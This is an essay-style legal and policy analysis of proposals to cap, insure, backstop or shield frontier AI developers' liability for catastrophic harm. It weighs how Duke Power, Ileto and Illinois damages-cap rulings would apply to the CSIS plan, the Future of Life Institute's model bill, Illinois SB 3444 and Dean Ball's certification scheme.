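CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop now and introduce it in stages. An official, perhaps the Treasury secretary, would have to certify that a defined type of AI model failure had caused losses above a set threshold. Private companies would bear roughly the first $500 million, and an industry-funded pool would pay the next few tens of billions. The government would cover losses beyond those two layers. The two figures come from a July 2026 report by insurers and AI researchers, and CSIS sets no limit on the government's share.

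CSIS wants Congress to have a national database of AI incidents and a survey of the losses that insurers refuse to cover before it chooses the amounts. It also wants a precise trigger. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in claims, and they did not settle until January 2024.

The CSIS plan is more generous to industry than the nuclear law CSIS cites as a model. CSIS says the government stands behind the reactor owners' pool, but the government's indemnity for large reactors ended in 1982. CSIS also argues that a backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe triggered it. This overlooks that developers might take more risks if they expected a rescue. The July report that supplied the figures warns of moral hazard in the federal terrorism insurance program.

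Renée Henson's proposal in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* covers a wider range of harms, including those from health care software and self-driving cars. It would combine government-backed insurance with a pricing model and official oversight, so that victims could recover losses that commercial insurers struggle to price. Using Price-Anderson as the model does not settle who pays or what the limit is, because Congress has changed both since 1957. The nuclear comparison also weakens as coverage widens, because a hospital or carmaker can usually pay for a single injury without government help.

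Friedman, a law student, proposes that if an AI developer causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the damages, other AI developers should pay the rest instead of taxpayers. Each company's share would depend on its estimated risk, calculated from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. By default, the others would owe nothing until the responsible company had run out of money, which would limit moral hazard. Friedman would consider an earlier trigger, such as a fixed dollar amount, if bankruptcy would interrupt valuable safety work or pass the company's assets to someone less careful.

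In the invented example, Friedman's default rule would leave the responsible developer with the same $0.25 billion incentive, because it would still lose its $50 billion. But the precaution would be worth another $2.25 billion to its competitors, assuming they could pay the remaining $450 billion. The competitors would have good reason to inspect the developer, share safety tools with it or pay for the precaution themselves. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption to let them cooperate.

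This is an advantage over a cap, although it requires competitors to learn a lot about each other's most secret work. The larger weakness is that a loss on the scale of the pandemic could bankrupt every frontier AI company. Friedman proposes no ceiling like the one on reactor owners' retrospective premiums, and the frontier AI industry has far fewer companies than the nuclear pool has reactors.

### Proposals for strict liability without a cap

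The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a July 2026 model bill for state legislatures from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness in at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths, injuries and property damage could add up over 12 months.

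The bill does not cap damages. It caps only the civil penalties that a state attorney general could seek on top of victims' claims. The limit is $5 million per violation, and it would not apply if the violation involved catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure.

Victims would not have to prove that the model was defective, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) calls a significant hurdle in ordinary product-liability cases. If one developer trained a model and another substantially modified it, victims could collect the full amount from either, and the two could then divide the cost. Businesses and people who only used the model would owe nothing under the bill, but other laws would still apply to them, so the bill stops short of Trout's exclusive liability. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost back to their customers.

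These provisions would make it much easier to win a case, but the bill does not require insurance or create a fund. An uninsured developer with $50 billion in assets would still gain only $0.25 billion from the precaution in the example. The bill's strict liability would help most with accidents that cause a few billion dollars in damage, which a large developer could pay from its own assets.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. Targeted News Service describes it as a discussion draft, which a member circulates before formally introducing a bill. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable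 care. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is closer to a negligence standard, since it would make developers liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

Strict liability alone, capped or not, would compensate the victims of a very large accident only as far as the developer could pay. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 and a certification plan by the policy writer Dean Ball would instead bar some claims against developers who meet stated conditions.

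## Whether the ruling would protect a limit on AI developers' liability

If a law limited what an AI developer owed, victims of a catastrophe could ask a court to strike the law down, and the developer would probably cite *Duke Power*. Many writers on AI liability borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, but a search found no work that applies the decision itself to AI. This section therefore infers what the ruling means for AI from the opinion and from later cases about other industries.

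The ruling would strongly support a federal law that copied the whole Act, including its fund and its waiver of defenses. It would offer much less support for a law that took away victims' claims and gave them nothing in return, because the Court left open whether the Constitution allows that. A state law would also have to satisfy the state's own constitution, which *Duke Power* did not interpret.

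### How the Court's premises compare with AI

| What the Court relied on | The position for frontier AI | Where the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| Companies would not build reactors without a cap | Developers have built frontier models without one | Policy, and when victims can sue |
| Official estimates made a loss above the cap look very unlikely | Insurers cannot estimate how often large losses will occur | Mostly policy, unless the cap is very low |
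| A federal agency licensed every reactor | Developers face nothing as strict | Policy |
| The Act guaranteed $560 million | Victims would have a fund only if the law created one | Law |
| The industry gave up its defenses | Victims would still have to prove fault in many cases | Law |
| Congress promised to act if the money ran out | Congress has made no such promise for AI | Law |

The first three differences should concern a legislator more than a judge, because rational-basis review rarely requires the legislature to produce evidence. In *Ileto v. Glock* (2009), for example, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a 2005 law protecting gun makers and sellers from many lawsuits over the criminal misuse of their products. The plaintiffs objected that the industry faced too few suits to affect it noticeably. The judges asked only whether Congress could rationally think that the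 suits burdened commerce, and had "no trouble" finding that it could, without weighing the numbers.

Congress could give an equally plausible reason for protecting AI developers, such as keeping insurance affordable or encouraging them to release useful products. It would not need to show that any developer had threatened to quit.

The Court relied on licensing only to answer the charge that the cap encouraged carelessness. Deterring carelessness in AI depends more on tort law. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan calls the advance regulation of foundation models (the general-purpose models behind most AI products) "anemic" and expects tort law to govern the frontier until that changes. Limiting tort claims would therefore remove more of the existing pressure on AI developers to take care than the nuclear cap removed from utilities. This is a serious policy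 objection, but a court would probably leave it to the legislature.

The first difference does affect when someone could sue. The neighbors in *Duke Power* could sue before any accident only because the plants probably depended on the Act. Plaintiffs would have trouble showing that frontier developers depend on a cap, since developers already operate without one. A federal challenge might therefore have to wait until a catastrophe produced victims with claims above the limit. Until then, developers would lack the certainty that the nuclear industry gained in 1978. When the case was heard, the judges would consider actual losses rather than estimates.

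### Whether victims must receive something in return

The Court left open whether due process requires a substitute remedy at all, and the last three differences bear on that question. A court reviewing a law with no fund, waiver or promise would have to decide it.

The U.S. Supreme Court could have settled the matter in *Fein v. Permanente Medical Group* (1985). A California jury had awarded Lawrence Fein about $1.29 million after his doctors failed to diagnose a heart attack. State law capped damages for pain, suffering and other non-financial losses at $250,000, so the judge cut that part of the award from $500,000 to $250,000, which reduced the total by about 19 percent. The Court dismissed Fein's appeal on the ground that it raised no substantial federal question.

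Justice White dissented, writing that *Duke Power* had left the question unresolved and that state courts were divided over it. Courts in California and Indiana had upheld such caps, while courts in Texas, New Hampshire, North Dakota and Ohio had struck them down under the federal Constitution.

The state courts disagreed mainly about what counts as a benefit to victims. California's highest court thought preserving a workable market for malpractice insurance was enough. North Dakota's court shared Burger's doubt that the Constitution requires a substitute, but struck down its state's cap because severely injured patients gave up damages in exchange for lower medical costs that everyone enjoyed. Defenders of an AI cap would face the same dispute if they argued that victims benefit from AI along with everyone else.

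*Fein* helps those defenders somewhat, because at the time such a dismissal counted as a ruling on the merits, even though the Court gave no reasons. But the cap in *Fein* did not limit recovery of medical costs or lost earnings, so a cap on everything that victims of a catastrophe could recover would go much further.

*Ileto* came closer to the question, because the gun law bars some claims completely. Victims of a shooting argued that the law had eliminated their pending lawsuit and given them nothing in return. The majority answered that the law had limited their remedies without abolishing them. They could still pursue claims against a Chinese manufacturer that had no federal firearms license, and the law also preserves several kinds of claim against licensed companies, including some for knowingly violating gun laws. The majority called these remaining claims "substitute remedies" and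 thought *Duke Power* did not help the plaintiffs.

Judge Berzon dissented in part. She read *Duke Power* as applying a somewhat stricter test than ordinary rational-basis review, because Burger had examined at length what victims would receive. Under that test, Congress might need a rational reason for providing no alternative remedy as well as for limiting the claims. She added that Congress had usually provided an alternative. People injured by the swine flu vaccine could sue the government instead of the manufacturer, and later laws created compensation schemes for childhood vaccine injuries and for victims of the September 11 attacks. She also gave a counterexample, a 2008 law that required courts to dismiss suits against telephone companies that had helped with government wiretaps.

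Berzon's account of the 1978 decision is more convincing than the Ninth Circuit majority's. The majority treated any surviving claim as a substitute, but the substitute Burger described was guaranteed money. Even so, the majority's view binds federal trial courts in nine western states, including California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2010, as noted in *Travieso v. Glock Incorporated*, a later gun case. Berzon was also concerned that Congress had ended a lawsuit already under way, which an AI law passed before any catastrophe would not do.

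### A copy of Price-Anderson for AI

If Congress passed an AI law with the same parts as the nuclear one, victims would lose any claim above the cap. In return, they would get a guaranteed fund, payment without proof of fault, a single court to divide the money fairly, and a promise that Congress would consider further help. The best argument for the law is that it would contain everything the Court counted as a substitute, so a judge could uphold it without deciding whether due process requires a substitute at all.

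The best argument that the ruling would not protect a limit on AI developers' liability is that the compensation fund might be too small. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a nuclear fund in place of victims' ordinary right to damages partly because the fund was about 1.65 times what Duke and its insurers could have paid. An AI developer with $50 billion in assets and $300 million of insurance, the amount OpenAI reportedly carries, could pay $50.3 billion, so a fund in the same proportion would hold about $83 billion. If Congress instead set the fund at the current nuclear figure of $16.3 billion, victims would receive about a third of what they could have collected without the law.

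Burger did not make that proportion a rule. But he upheld the $560 million figure "at this stage in the private development" of nuclear power, so an opponent could argue that a rich industry needs less protection than a new one. A federal AI law modeled on the Price-Anderson Act would very probably survive if its cap were high. If the cap were far below what developers could pay, the law would still have a good chance, but its defenders could no longer argue that it usually left victims better off.

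### A cap with no fund

A bare cap would reduce what victims recover only if the developer could pay more than the cap. Under a $20 billion cap, the victims of a developer with $50 billion would lose up to $30 billion. If the developer had only $10 billion, the cap would change nothing, because the developer would run out of money before reaching it. Victims would gain nothing from the cap in either case.

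Defenders of a limit on AI developers' liability would point out that Chief Justice Burger treated the nuclear cap as an economic regulation. They could add that damages caps have become common. By 2010, the defendants in an Illinois malpractice case could list 19 other states that capped non-financial damages, including three of the four states whose courts had struck down earlier caps.

Opponents would answer that the Court upheld the nuclear cap only alongside a compensation fund, a waiver of legal defenses and Congress's promise to act after an accident. The Court described these together as the substitute for victims' lost rights. A cap on AI developers' liability alone would provide none of them, and it would reduce compensation when a developer could have paid in full.

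A federal court would probably uphold the cap, because economic laws rarely fail rational-basis review. The court would apply the test from *Duke Power*, but the developer would need *Ileto* or a similar case to argue that victims need not receive a substitute remedy. *Ileto* is an imperfect fit because it involved a law that eliminated some claims entirely, while a cap preserves every claim up to the limit. That is better for victims, but after a large catastrophe each might collect only a small fraction of their loss.

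### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Senate Bill 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The bill would shield some AI developers from liability instead of capping it. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. They would owe nothing for "critical harms" unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

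A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human control in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The protocol would have to summarize how the developer tests for dangers, what level of risk triggers action, and how it protects the model from theft. The developer could redact trade secrets, and no official would have to approve the document. The developer would have to follow the protocol before releasing the model, but the text does not clearly require it to keep doing so afterward. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting European Union safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.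 A developer would not need new documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated.

Suppose a developer carelessly released a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, and 200 people died. Under the bill, their families could not sue the developer for negligence. They could still sue the attacker, who would probably have little money, or try to prove that the developer had been reckless, which usually means it consciously ignored a serious risk. In exchange for their negligence claims, they would receive the same published safety documents as everyone else. The bill provides no fund, insurance or waiver of defenses.

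The threshold also produces an odd result, because it would protect developers from negligence suits only when the harm was large enough. If the same carelessness killed 90 people and did little other damage, their families could sue.

The bill's best defense in federal court is that it rewards developers for disclosing how they manage risk, which is a rational purpose. *Ileto* suggests that the remaining claims could count as a substitute, and Illinois could defend the threshold by arguing that only very large claims threaten to bankrupt a developer. But Burger upheld the nuclear cap partly because he thought losses above it were extremely unlikely. Under SB 3444, an uncompensated loss would be the intended result whenever the shield applied.

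The bill would probably pass the federal test in a court that followed *Ileto*. But *Duke Power* is poor authority for upholding it, because the bill lacks almost everything the Court praised in the nuclear law.

The bill is unlikely to reach any court soon. In April, experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass. OpenAI had testified in support of the bill, and Cutinello, who covered a Senate hearing, described it as the company's initiative. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that in May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability shield and had been "silent" on it. Her explanation is hard to accept fully because the disclosure rules were conditions for obtaining the shield and would have done little without it.

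On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, the last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed a different bill, Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. It requires large developers to hire independent auditors and to disclose how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that no other state AI law has such an audit requirement, and that most of Senate Bill 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027.

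### Why a state shield also faces the state's constitution

A state law must comply with both the federal Constitution and the state's own constitution. The state's highest court makes the final decision on what the state constitution means, so a developer that won under *Duke Power* could still lose under the Illinois constitution. A valid federal law would avoid this problem, because it overrides state constitutions as well as ordinary state law. It would also apply nationwide, whereas an Illinois liability shield might not protect a developer from a suit under another state's law.

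Illinois courts have been unusually willing to strike down damages caps. In *Wright v. Central Du Page Hospital* (1976), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a $500,000 limit on the total damages a malpractice victim could recover. The state constitution forbids "special legislation", meaning laws that favor one group without a good reason. The court thought it arbitrary to limit recovery only for medical malpractice.

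The defendants compared the limit to workers' compensation and argued that society got lower insurance premiums and medical costs in return. The court replied that this benefit did not extend to the most seriously injured patients, who might not even recover their medical expenses. It also noted that the law had not made malpractice easier to prove. However, it declined to say that the legislature must always provide a substitute when it abolishes a claim.

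In *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997), the same court struck down a $500,000 cap on non-financial damages that covered a much wider range of injury cases. It again found special legislation, because one group of injured people would bear the whole cost of any savings. It also found that the cap violated the separation of powers. Illinois judges can reduce an excessive jury award after looking at the facts, and if the plaintiff refuses the reduction, the judge orders a new trial. The cap took over this judicial role by reducing awards automatically, without the plaintiff's consent.

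The Illinois Supreme Court relied on that second objection in *Lebron v. Gottlieb Memorial Hospital* (2010). A 2005 law had capped non-financial malpractice damages at $1 million for hospitals and $500,000 for doctors. Four justices held that the law violated the separation of powers, and that a rational purpose could not make it constitutional. Courts in several other states had rejected the same objection to their states' caps, but the majority followed *Best*.

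An AI damages cap would therefore be hard to defend in Illinois, even if it came with a fund. In *Lebron*, the state's attorney general defended the cap as part of a balanced package and compared it to workers' compensation. The majority answered that being part of a package does not make a cap valid. A state that wanted to copy Price-Anderson might do better to replace lawsuits with a compensation scheme, as workers' compensation does, than to order judges to cut jury awards.

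SB 3444 would have stopped negligence claims before a jury could award damages, so there would have been no award to cut. The defendants in *Lebron* warned that striking down the cap would endanger laws that shield volunteer rescuers, landowners who let the public use their land for free, and others from negligence liability. The court declined to rule on those laws but noted that none of them forces a judge to reduce a jury's award to a fixed limit. The separation-of-powers argument is therefore much weaker against a shield like SB 3444 than against a cap.

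The special-legislation argument is stronger. Like the limit in *Wright*, the shield would place its whole burden on the people hurt in the worst accidents. It would also favor frontier developers over the maker of a smaller model that caused the same harm. Illinois courts nominally apply a rational-basis test to this argument too, but in *Best* they applied it strictly enough to strike down a cap that the legislature had supported with detailed findings.

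Illinois could answer that the legislature has broad power to change the common law, and that frontier models pose a distinct risk. Its position would be strongest on wrongful-death claims, because Illinois created the right to bring them by statute, and the court in *Wright* accepted that the legislature may limit a claim it has created. Injury claims have a common-law history, so a court could uphold the shield against wrongful-death claims but strike it down for injury claims. The outcome is hard to predict, but this challenge would be a greater threat to the shield than one based on *Duke Power*.

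### Ball's certification plan

Under Dean Ball's plan, developers would have to do more to earn protection. The government would authorize and oversee private bodies that set safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

A victim of misuse could no longer sue the developer but could still sue the customer. Claims over the developer's own conduct would survive where the misuse protection doesn't apply. In exchange for the lost claim, victims would get a lower risk of an accident, but no money if one happens.

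The gun law is a closer precedent for this plan than the nuclear one because it also protects companies from paying for harm that others cause with their products. The *Ileto* majority thought that leaving other claims in place was enough. Congress could also point to a clear purpose, since the protection would give developers a reason to accept standards they might otherwise avoid. If certification worked, it could help potential victims more than the right to sue a developer after a catastrophe.

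The strongest objection is that victims would bear the losses from a certifier's mistakes. A customer who used a model to attack a power grid could pay for only a fraction of the damage, and the developer would be protected even if the certifier had approved weak safeguards. *Duke Power* does little to answer this objection, because Burger treated nuclear licensing as a reason to expect care, not as compensation. In Illinois, a court could also liken the safety benefit to the lower medical costs that the state's high court refused to count as compensation in *Wright*.

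*Wright* raises another difficulty for a state version. The court also struck down malpractice panels on which a doctor and a lawyer could outvote a judge on questions of law and fact, because only courts may exercise judicial power. A certifier would only loosely resemble those panels, since it would assess a developer before any accident and would not decide anyone's lawsuit. The resemblance would be much closer if a certificate also settled whether the developer had been negligent in a particular case.
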